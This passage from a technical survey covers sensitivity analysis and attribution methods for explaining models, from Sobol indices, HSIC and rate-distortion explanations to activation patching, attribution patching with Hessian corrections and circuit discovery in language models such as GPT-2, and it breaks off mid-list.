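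Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, calculated Sobol indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight clinical measurements. They used 65,536 sample points and found that even this small network needed a large sample to separate the indices clearly. The leading features were glucose, body mass index and age. A network trained on these three plus insulin was right for about 80% of test patients, compared with 82.5% for the original network and 69% for one trained on the other four features. This shows that these four measurements carry most of the information about diabetes. It is weaker evidence about how the original network uses them, because a retrained network can use the features differently. Miao and Matveev consider the method practically impossible for large image classifiers.

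### Sobol indices for a single image

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, had already reduced the number of features by dividing the photograph into an 11 by 11 grid and treating the brightness of each of the 121 regions as one feature. A mask gives each region a number between 0 and 1, and multiplying the region's pixels by that number fades them towards black. They generated the masks with a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possibilities more evenly than independent draws, and estimated total indices by Jansen's method. With N = 32, this took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs of the classifier per image.

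The total Sobol index is a global measure, but here the input distribution consists of darkened copies of one photograph. The result therefore explains the classifier's prediction for that photograph, not which regions or patterns matter to the classifier across photographs in general.

Fel and colleagues tested the rankings on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by greying out pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and recording how quickly the score for the predicted class fell. Lower numbers mean a faster fall. They compared their method with integrated gradients, RISE (which averages random on-off masks weighted by the classifier's score), and occlusion (which covers one region at a time).

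| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The Sobol index beat RISE on all four networks with half as many runs, but integrated gradients did better than the Sobol index on three of them. Occlusion did worse than a random order on all four, which is so surprising that its scores probably reflect the implementation more than the method.

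In a second test, the highest-ranked pixel had to fall inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the Sobol index succeeded 87.7% of the time for VGG16 and 89.6% for ResNet50, compared with 86.9% and 86.4% for RISE. It took 6.4 seconds per image, while RISE took 13.2. Grad-CAM, which uses the model's gradients and internal activations, scored 86.6% and 90.4% and took only 0.015 seconds. The Sobol method is therefore most useful when the analyst can't access the model's gradients or activations.

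An experiment with film reviews shows how much the mask distribution matters. Masks that deleted about half of the words at a time gave less faithful rankings than deleting one word at a time. On the language model BERT, the total index scored 0.662 and single deletions scored 0.531 (lower is better). Fel and colleagues attribute this gap to the masks, which often removed the words that decided the classification. When they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, the total index's score improved to 0.527.

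Later work has been less encouraging about whether such maps help people. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that when users tried methods of this kind, including relatives of the Sobol method, the maps were enough to spot biases in simple cases but of little use for understanding models in complex ones. He suggests this may be partly because a map shows which parts of an input matter to a model but not what the model detects in them.

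### A kernel measure of dependence

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) reduced the number of runs by replacing variance with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. HSIC uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. A common choice is exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), which is 1 when a = b and approaches 0 as a and b move apart.

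After n runs of the model, the analyst fills one n by n table with the similarity between the feature's values in each pair of runs, and another with the similarity between the outputs. The analyst then subtracts averages so that every row and column of both tables sums to zero. The estimate of HSIC is the average product of corresponding entries. It is large if runs with similar feature values also tend to have similar outputs. With enough data and a suitable kernel, it approaches zero only if the feature and the output are independent.

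The same n runs work for every feature, whereas Jansen's method needs N extra runs for each one. Novello and colleagues blacked out each region of an image with probability one half and calculated the HSIC between each region's mask and the classifier's score. Their explanations were as faithful as those of the best earlier methods that need only the model's outputs, and were up to eight times faster to compute.

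HSIC can detect effects that a first-order Sobol index misses. For the product x₁x₂, knowing x₁ changes how widely the output varies but not its average, so x₁ has a positive HSIC and a first-order index of zero. HSIC can still miss interactions when it is calculated for one feature at a time. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, each coin alone is independent of the output and has an HSIC of zero. Novello and colleagues address this by calculating HSIC for pairs of regions and subtracting the values for each region alone, with a kernel chosen so that the remainder measures only the interaction.

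*A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (Larsen and Alexanderian, 2026) extends HSIC to correlated features. Its first-order index is the HSIC of one feature divided by the HSIC of all features. Its total index is 1 minus the same ratio for all the other features. These ratios can only be read as shares if adding a feature never lowers HSIC, which ordinary Gaussian kernels don't guarantee. Larsen and Alexanderian therefore adjust each kernel so that it averages to zero over the feature's distribution, then add 1. They prove that HSIC then never falls as features are added, so both indices stay between 0 and 1.

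They compared the indices on a portfolio worth

20X₁ + 16X₂ + 12X₃ + 10X₄ + 4X₅

where each feature is normal with variance 1. At the strongest correlations they tried, X₅ has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁ and 0.3 with X₃, while X₄ is independent of the rest. Total HSIC ranks X₅ above X₃ and X₄, and the total Sobol index ranks it last. To decide between them, they fixed one feature at its mean and looked at the distribution of the output. Fixing X₅ changed it considerably and fixing X₄ hardly changed it, so they concluded that the HSIC ranking was more accurate.

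The same example favours the Sobol index for choosing the features of an explanation. Fixing X₅ removes 34% of the output variance, while fixing X₄ removes 6%, because X₅ is correlated with X₁ and fixing it also restricts X₁. But someone who knows the other four features can almost work out X₅, so omitting it leaves a distortion of only 0.06% of the variance, compared with 6% for omitting X₄. An analyst with room for four features should therefore leave out X₅. The HSIC ranking of these three features matches how much each one explains alone, rather than how much distortion results from omitting it.

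HSIC also depends on the kernel width σ. The usual rule sets σ to the median distance between samples, but Larsen and Alexanderian found in preliminary tests that this rule works poorly when there are many features.

### Rate-distortion explanations

All the methods so far score features or sets that the analyst proposes. Rate-distortion explanation methods instead search for the smallest adequate set for one prediction. Macdonald and colleagues count a set as adequate if its distortion stays below a chosen limit. Their version of distortion is defined for a single input and redraws only the omitted features. "Rate" is the number of features in the set, by analogy with the number of bits in a compressed file.

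Macdonald and colleagues analysed how hard this search is for yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. Given a limit of k features, the problem is to decide whether some set of that size fixes the answer with at least a chosen probability. Even checking one proposed set means counting how many combinations of the other features' values leave the answer unchanged, and forty free features have about a trillion combinations. They prove that the problem is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that combine such a search with such counting, which means that it is as hard as any problem in the class.

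Even approximating the smallest adequate set is hard in the worst case. Selecting all d features always works, and the result is at most d times larger than necessary. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500. The proof constructs a model for which a small adequate set exists only if a given logical formula has a solution, so a good approximation would solve a famously hard problem. A bank's actual model may be much easier than these constructed ones.

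Macdonald and colleagues therefore relax the problem by giving each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and feeding the model a mixture of the feature's actual value and a random one in that proportion. Gradient descent then minimises the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them towards zero. To avoid sampling at every step, they estimate the distortion by passing means and variances through the network layer by layer, treating each layer's activations as normally distributed.

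They tested the method on 50 handwritten digits and 50 small photographs. Starting from a random image, they restored the original pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the output returned to its original value. Their method did best on the digits. On the photographs, it did best when few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better once more had been. The test favours their method to some extent, because it measures almost exactly what the method minimises.

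The penalty controls the size of the set only indirectly. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) instead limits the sum of the weights to k and minimises the distortion within that limit. A solution for one k can be poor for others, so the paper also averages the solutions for several values of k to rank the features. This version did better than the original method on the same kind of test.

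### How averaging over inputs changes the search

The search is easier when one set of features must serve all inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) compare this global search with the local search for a single input's features, for classifiers, in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They score a set for one input by the probability that a random input with the same values for the selected features gets the same label. The global score is the average of this probability over all inputs.

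The loan model approves only applicants with neither a past bankruptcy nor a current default. Suppose the four combinations are equally common, and the model rejects an applicant who has a default but no bankruptcy. The probability of rejection is 75% for a random applicant, but 50% for a random applicant with no bankruptcy. Adding the fact that this applicant has no bankruptcy therefore makes the explanation of the rejection worse. But adding a feature can't make explanations worse on average. Over all applicants, the probability that resampling the omitted features gives the same label is 62.5% when the explanation includes no features, 75% with bankruptcy alone and 100% with both.

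Because the global score never falls when a feature is added, one pass through the features is enough to find a set with no unnecessary ones. The procedure starts with all the features and tries removing each in turn, leaving it out if the score stays above the required level. No feature has to be tried twice, since one that was needed in a larger set is still needed in a smaller one. Bassan and colleagues prove that such a set can be found in polynomial time for any classifier if the input distribution is a given dataset. For a single input, even finding such a set is NP-hard for decision trees, because removing one feature can make a previously needed one removable.

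A set with no superfluous features may not be the smallest possible. When the features are independent, a feature adds at least as much to the global score of a larger set as to that of a smaller one. In the loan example, default adds 12.5 percentage points on its own and 25 once bankruptcy is known. Bassan and colleagues use this property to show that greedy selection finds a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, as long as the dataset is fixed. They also prove that, for a single input, no bounded factor is achievable.

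The guarantee is limited because the factor depends on the dataset. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) also notes that a dataset covers a negligible part of a large input space, so a feature set chosen using it may miss interactions that appear elsewhere in the space.

### Finding sets with Fourier coefficients

Koriche and Bounia fix the number of features, k, and look for the set with the lowest error, where the error is the probability that two inputs with the same selected values get different labels. If the labels are coded as −1 and 1, half the squared difference between two labels is 2 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The error is therefore half the distortion, so finding the set with the lowest error for a classifier is the same problem as minimising distortion.

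Their method uses the Fourier expansion of the classifier, which splits it into uncorrelated terms much as Sobol's decomposition does. In the loan example, let a be 1 for no bankruptcy and −1 for a bankruptcy, and let b be the same for default. With approval coded as 1, the model is

f = −½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab

The squared coefficients are each ¼ and sum to 1. For any set K, let W be the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in K, including the constant. Koriche and Bounia prove that

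error of K = ½(1 − W)

Keeping only *a* gives W = ¼ + ¼ = ½ and an error of 25%, which agrees with the 75% above. Once the analyst knows the large coefficients, they can compare sets of features by addition, without running the model again.

The difficulty is finding the large coefficients, since forty yes-or-no features have about a trillion. The algorithm does this in three steps:

1. Sort the coefficients into groups by which of the first few features they involve. Estimate each group's sum of squares from pairs of inputs that share the values of all the remaining features. Discard groups with a small sum, and split the others by the next feature until only single coefficients are left.
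2. Discard every feature that contributes little to the coefficients found.
3. Calculate W for every set of up to k of the remaining features and choose the highest.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set has an error within ε of the lowest possible. The running time is polynomial in d, (ck/ε)^k and ln(1/δ), where c is the largest number of values that any feature takes. It therefore grows much faster with the size of the explanation, k, than with the number of features, d. For yes-or-no features, raising k by one roughly quadruples the number of model runs, and halving ε multiplies it by about sixteen.

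The guarantee assumes that the features are independent and take finitely many values, each with a positive probability. The analyst must also be able to run the classifier on any combination of values.

Koriche and Bounia compared their Fourier method with greedy selection on artificial classifiers designed to mislead greedy selection. In one, a single feature determines the label half the time. Otherwise the label depends on whether an odd or even number of several other features are present, so none of those features helps until all of them are known. Greedy selection chose the single feature and then usually stopped, leaving an error of 25% in 28 of 30 runs where k was 3 or more. The Fourier method found the full set in all 40 of its runs.

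The difference was much smaller on real data. They trained neural networks on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features, converted to yes-or-no values, and looked for sets of one to five features. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy selection in 211. But greedy selection's error was never more than 1.8 percentage points above the minimum, and the Fourier method's never more than 0.4. With k = 5, greedy selection finished in under a second, while the Fourier method took between 4 and 41 minutes. For models like these, greedy selection is a reasonable first choice, and the Fourier method is worth trying when the analyst suspects strong interactions.

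These results reflect the algorithm's performance in practice more than its guarantee. The experiments used a hundredth of the samples that the theory requires and set ε = 0.35, although the error of even an empty set can't exceed 0.5. With about 60 features, a run takes several hours and the second step can discard every feature.

Independence is also a strong assumption for real records. For COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, the best three features were whether the person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. The method treats the two age features as independent, so its error of 13.8% is calculated partly from impossible defendants who are both over 31 and under 25. Koriche and Bounia say that correlated features remain an open problem for their approach.

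## Estimating large changes inside a language model

Researchers often explain a language model's output by its internal components instead of its input features. Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a block of thousands of neurons. Researchers aim to rank these components by how much the output changes when they replace a component's activation with its value from another input.

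Such a replacement can be a large change, and derivatives at one input may estimate its effect poorly. Rerunning the model for each component avoids this problem but is slow.

### Activation patching

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". A second prompt changes the repeated "John" to "Sally", so the model has little reason to prefer Mary to John. Activation patching measures how much one attention head contributes to the right answer:

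1. Run the model on the second prompt and store the head's activation.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but insert the stored activation in place of the head's own and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Record the change in the output, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

The result is exact for that pair of prompts, but every component needs its own run. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for such tests, has only 144 attention heads. However, researchers often also want to rank the connections between its components, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 of those in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

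Activation patching resembles the resampling estimate of the total Sobol index, since both methods change one feature and run the model again. If the activations were independent and the prompts were random, half the average squared change in the output would equal the distortion from omitting that activation. But activations from the same text are far from independent. Researchers also usually choose prompts that differ in one respect, so the scores measure the effect of that difference rather than the model's behaviour on text in general.

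### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the extra runs with a linear estimate. If δ is the change in a component's activation and g is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, then

change in output ≈ g·δ

One run on each prompt gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives g for every component.

For example, suppose a head's activation is a single number a, and the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a)) when everything else stays fixed. On the original prompt a is 2, so the probability is 0.881. On the second prompt a is 0, and inserting that value into the original run lowers the probability to 0.5. Activation patching measures this fall as 0.381. The slope at a = 2 is 0.105, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.210.

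An error this large can change the ranking of heads. If replacing a second head lowers the probability by 0.3, and the output is linear in that head's activation, attribution patching predicts its effect exactly. It therefore ranks the second head above the first, although the first has the larger effect.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also multiplies a slope by a change, but it uses an average slope. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the calculation in a form that has five steps:

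1. Choose a reference input x′, such as a black image or the second prompt.
2. Place k evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to the actual input x.
3. Compute the gradient at each point.
4. Average the slopes for each feature.
5. Multiply each feature's average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the amount by which the feature differs from its reference value.

With enough points, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For (x₁ + x₂)² at the point (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, both slopes rise from 0 to 6 along the line and average 3. The scores are therefore 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 1 × 3 = 3 for x₂, which add up to the output of 9.

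Completeness also lets the analyst check the calculation. Five points, at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way, give an average slope of 3.6 and a total of 10.8, which is too high. Fifty points give 9.18. But a correct total doesn't guarantee that each score predicts what happens when its feature changes. Impossibility results make this limit precise.

If no single reference input is a natural choice, an analyst can average the scores over many references drawn from the training data. This variant is called expected gradients.

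### Integrated Hessians

An integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so the same calculation can split it further. Janizek and colleagues do this in Integrated Hessians, which gives a score to every pair of features. For two different features i and j, the score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × the average of st × (second derivative at x′ + st(x − x′))

where s and t each range evenly from 0 to 1. A feature paired with itself gets an extra term that contains first derivatives.

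In the example, x₁ paired with itself scores 5, x₂ paired with itself scores 2, and the mixed pair scores 1 in each order. The four scores add up to 9, and the two with x₁ first add up to 6, which is the integrated-gradients score of x₁. Butler, Feng and Djurić (*Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, 2025) extend the method to groups of three or more features by applying the calculation repeatedly. They also show that the mixed scores are zero whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature.

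Janizek and colleagues interpret a feature's score with itself as its main effect after subtracting the interactions. This is misleading for products. At (2, 1), the terms of x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ are 4, 1 and 4. Integrated Hessians gives the mixed pairs only 2 of the product term's 4 and adds the other 2 to the features' own scores. A feature can therefore have a large score with itself even if it has no effect alone.

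The mixed scores can still show how two models differ. Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained transformer correctly classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller network classified it as negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad".

### Zero gradients at the starting input

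Attribution patching can miss an effect almost completely if the component is saturated. Suppose the head in the earlier example starts at a = 10 and the second prompt gives a = −4. The probability falls by 0.982, but the slope at 10 is only 0.000045, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.0006. Including the second derivative at a = 10 raises the prediction only to 0.005. Integrated gradients with five points predicts a fall of 0.925.

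Hanna and colleagues apply this idea to the connections between components, which they call edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input. Their variant, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over five blends of the two prompts. They blend the prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, because words themselves can't be averaged. Five forward and backward passes are enough to score all the edges.

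Some loss functions, such as KL divergence, have a zero gradient at the starting input. KL divergence measures how far a changed output distribution is from the original one, so it is at its minimum of zero before anything changes. EAP would therefore give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG can use this loss because the gradients at the blended inputs are not zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They used the scores to select a circuit, a set of edges that should reproduce the model's behaviour. They then replaced the activations on all other edges with those from the second prompt and measured how much of the original performance remained, a quantity called faithfulness.

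EAP-IG's circuits for completing "Tirana, the capital of" were at least 0.2 more faithful than EAP's at every size, on a scale where 1 means full performance. EAP's circuits for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges. The smaller circuits lacked an essential edge from the input to the first MLP, and many of their heads received no input from the rest of the circuit. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

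EAP-IG did better than EAP mainly among the top 50 edges, which matter most for a short explanation. Over all edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the true one, and EAP-IG's total error in estimating the effects of patching was not consistently smaller than EAP's.

### A path that avoids flat regions

Averaging gradients along a straight line can waste steps on flat regions. In the example that starts at a = 10, two of the five gradients account for 96% of the estimate. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found an edge on the IOI task whose gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path.

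EAP-GP uses a path that depends on the model. Each step moves the current activations in the direction that most rapidly brings the model's output closer to its output on the second prompt. The method then averages the gradients at the points along this path and multiplies the average by the difference between the original and replacement activations.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues compared circuits in GPT-2 small that omitted 97.5% of the edges. In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete phrases such as "from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a later year.

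| Method | Faithfulness, IOI | Faithfulness, Greater-Than | Seconds, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 |

The new path made a large difference on IOI but a small one on Greater-Than, where EAP already worked well. It also took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG. Using more than five steps sometimes reduced faithfulness, so more computation does not always make the score more accurate. Neither EAP-IG nor EAP-GP is guaranteed to satisfy completeness, because their gradients come from points off the straight line between the two activations.

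### Quadratic and cubic errors

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead correct attribution patching with second derivatives. By Taylor's theorem, its error for one component is

actual change − g·δ = ½δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the component's activation. If L limits how fast the Hessian changes along the line from the original activation to its replacement, the remainder is at most L × (length of δ)³/6. Halving the change therefore divides the quadratic term by four and the limit on the remainder by eight.

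To check the bound, Zhang and Wang estimated L from the Hessian at three points on each line. The bound held for 82% of the combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A true bound would always hold, but three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest.

The correction adds ½δᵀHδ to g·δ. It needs one Hessian-vector product. For the head that starts at a = 2, the estimates are:

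| Replacement value of a | Actual fall | Attribution patching | With Hessian correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.105 | 0.145 |
| 0 | 0.381 | 0.210 | 0.370 |
| −2 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 1.060 |
| −4 | 0.863 | 0.630 | 2.069 |

The correction removes most of the error for the two smaller changes. For the two larger ones, it predicts that the probability falls by more than its starting value of 0.881, which is impossible. The slope gets steeper as a falls from 2 to 0 and flattens out again below 0, but the Hessian at a = 2 extrapolates the steepening indefinitely.

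### Dividing the change into steps

The multi-step correction divides δ into K equal parts. At the start of each part, it computes a new gradient and Hessian-vector product, which it uses to estimate the change over that part. It then adds up the K estimates. Each part's remainder is at most 1/K³ of the original error bound, so the total error is at most 1/K² of that bound.

For the change from 2 to −4, the estimated fall is 0.920 with three steps and 0.878 with six, and the actual fall is 0.863. Doubling the number of steps reduces the error from 0.057 to 0.015, about a quarter of its previous size. The second derivatives now make the estimate larger on one side of a = 0 and smaller on the other, as they should, given the shape of the curve.

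Like integrated gradients, the multi-step correction uses derivatives taken along a path. It assumes that the slope changes linearly between neighbouring points, whereas integrated gradients assumes that it is constant. Each step is therefore more accurate but takes two backward passes instead of one.

### Curvature inside and after a component

Some earlier corrections looked only at the component's own nonlinearity. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, the chain rule gives the second derivative of the model's output M with respect to z as

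M″ × f′(z)² + M′ × f″(z)

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The first term comes from the curvature of the later layers and the second from the neuron itself.

Zhang and Wang found that the full second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) in three families of models, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using f″(z) to correct attribution patching produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction. They concluded that most of the error comes from the later layers.

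This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The neuron's own contribution is M′ × f″(z), and M′ varies in size and sign across neurons, so f″(z) alone would predict the error badly even if the later layers were linear.

Another of their results suggests that a neuron's activation function greatly affects the error of attribution patching. Replacing the neuron's value just before this function has the same effect on the model as replacing the corresponding value just after it. Yet in Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% before the function and 4% after it. The conclusion is more convincing for attention heads. Zhang and Wang replaced the heads' outputs, so the curvature could come only from later calculations.

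### Errors before and after correction

The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model and task. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 families and had 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and completing factual statements. For the last two, the second prompt had one word or word fragment replaced at random. Zhang and Wang compared their corrections with attribution patching, integrated gradients, Integrated Hessians and GIM, which changes how gradients pass through the attention calculation.

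They measured the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These seven cases show the main patterns:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
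| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases, by between 4% and 92%. In the remaining case, Pythia-410M on IOI, the replacements were so large that the correction more than doubled the error, as in the example with a = −4. Five steps brought the error below that of attribution patching again.

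Zhang and Wang also report that the one-step correction reduces errors for attention heads by 72% to 90%. These reductions match the median errors over all heads, not the errors for the top five. Most heads change the output very little, so a method can have a low median error and still have large errors for the few heads that an explanation would include.

Large errors remained on factual statements with every correction tried, and coarse steps may not be the main reason. When the path changes only one head, integrated gradients should approach the exact result of activation patching as the number of points grows. But on the IOI task with Pythia-410M, the error of integrated gradients rose from 17.3% with 10 points to 18.5% with 35. This error probably comes from something else, such as limited numerical precision or a mismatch between the two calculations.

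GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching for the top five heads in 12 of 13 cases. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts, however, GIM reduced the error for Pythia-410M's attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, while the one-step correction reduced it to 1.0%. Integrated Hessians was less accurate than the five-step correction in all nine cases that included both. Its factor st averages ¼, whereas the quadratic term in a Taylor expansion has a factor of ½.

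### The cost of correction

With 10 backward passes per head, the five-step correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied in seven of nine cases, and the correction did better in the other two. Zhang and Wang describe their method as needing 3.5 times less compute on Pythia-410M's IOI task, because it was more accurate with 10 passes than integrated gradients was with 35. But integrated gradients was also more accurate with 10 passes than with 35, so the fairer comparison is the tie with 10 passes each.

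The difference is larger for big models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so integrated gradients with ten points per head needs 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that one task would take about 25 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 hours for the one-step correction. EAP-IG is also practical at this size because it scores all edges together. However, it changes every component at once, so its scores mix a component's own effect with the effects of changes elsewhere.

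The fast version of the Hessian correction has a similar weakness. It multiplies the Hessian by the changes in all components at once and then divides the result among them. Each component's share therefore includes interactions with other components' changes, which activation patching of that component alone excludes.

### Flagging unreliable estimates

The size of the correction relative to the original estimate gives a reliability score:

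R = |½δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

An R near zero suggests that attribution patching is accurate, while an R near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate. In the example, R is 0.76 for the change from 2 to 0, and the actual error is 0.81 times the estimate. For the change from 2 to −4, R is 2.3, but the error is only 0.37 times the estimate. R correctly indicates in both cases that the estimate is inaccurate, but it predicts the size of the error poorly when the change is large.

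Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of these components, including 89% of those whose estimates had errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score identified errors much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects.

They suggest screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with a high R. On the IOI task with GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation. But the numerator of R is the one-step correction itself, so anyone who has computed R for every component can apply that correction to all of them without further computation. Flagging saves computation only if the flagged components then get a more computationally intensive treatment, such as the multi-step correction or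 activation patching.

One attention head in GPT-2's fourth layer (counting from zero) had a true effect on IOI of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so a list of the top 20 heads would include it only after the correction. Its R was 1.32, well above the threshold. In a perfectly flat region, a head would also be flagged, because Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite when g·δ is zero, but the one-step correction would add nothing because the Hessian there is also zero.

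### Finding circuits from paraphrases

All of these methods need a second prompt, and a different choice of prompt can lead to a different circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid this with Spectral Circuit Analysis, which looks for patterns in gradients across many examples of a task. These are gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, not its activations. The method has four steps:

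1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 examples, and average the gradients over each set of paraphrases to reduce the influence of wording.
2. Divide the gradients into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer.
3. In each block, use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the total squared length of the gradients.
4. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of those directions per weight, multiplied by how consistently the block's gradients point the same way.

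The directions in step 3 are the leading eigenvectors of an AGOP, computed over weights instead of inputs. The score therefore averages over a distribution of examples, whereas a patching score starts from a pair of prompts. In step 4, a minor direction that passes the 95% cutoff counts as much as the leading one.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG on 12 tasks. They replaced the activations of the highest-ranked heads with those from a contrasting prompt and recorded how quickly the model's performance fell. This test requires contrasting prompts, although the method ranks the heads without them.

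On GPT-2 small, the spectral ranking was close to the EAP rankings on most tasks. On four tasks, including naming countries and choosing gendered pronouns for professions, it beat all three EAP rankings within the first ten heads. On three others it did worse, needing 20 to 40 heads to remove about 80% of the performance, while EAP-IG needed 5 to 15. Rankings based only on the length or the consistency of the gradients did worse than the spectral ranking, which suggests that the shared directions contain useful information.

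For IOI, earlier researchers had identified 26 heads by hand. The top ten heads in both the spectral and EAP-IG rankings were all among these 26. Further down, the spectral method missed more of the known heads. Its average precision, which is 1 if all 26 come first, was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods.

The results were less stable on Pythia-160M, the only other model in the study. The spectral method did about as well as the EAP methods on six tasks but needed more heads on three that involved gender or professions. On the two Greater-Than tasks, the test was erratic for every method, including random rankings, because the model's performance differed too little between the original and contrasting prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues see the method as a complement to patching and suggest using its directions to decide which contrasts to patch.

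## Finding influential directions in a language model's activations

Activation patching and its approximations need a replacement value, which usually comes from a second prompt. With only one prompt and no particular contrast in mind, a researcher can still ask which changes to an early layer's activations would most alter a later layer's activations. This treats the early activations as the input and the later ones as the output, and ranks directions in the input by how much they affect the output.

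Let Δ(v) be the change in a later layer's activations when a researcher adds a vector v to an earlier layer's activations. A local measure estimates Δ from its derivatives at v = 0, while a finite-size search runs the model with vectors of a chosen length added to the earlier layer.

### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

For small v, Δ(v) is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the later activations with respect to the early ones. Among all v of length 1, the first right singular vector of J makes Jv longest, and that length is the first singular value. The second right singular vector does the same among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These vectors are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, the matrix vision researchers used to find eigen-distortions. Power iteration can therefore find them without computing the whole Jacobian.

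For example, suppose the early layer has two activations, a and b, which are both 0 on the current prompt, and the later layer computes 2a and 10 × max(0, b − 1). The leading singular vector points along a, with singular value 2, and b has singular value 0. But adding 2 to b takes it past the threshold at 1 and changes the later layer by 10, while adding 2 to a changes it by 4.

Like an unscaled gradient, a singular value also ignores how much the activations vary in practice.

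### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, corrected for this variation. They wanted a set of directions that would be easier to interpret than individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Their method works backwards from the last layer:

1. Collect a layer's activations over a dataset and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Discard those with almost no variance and rescale the rest to variance 1.
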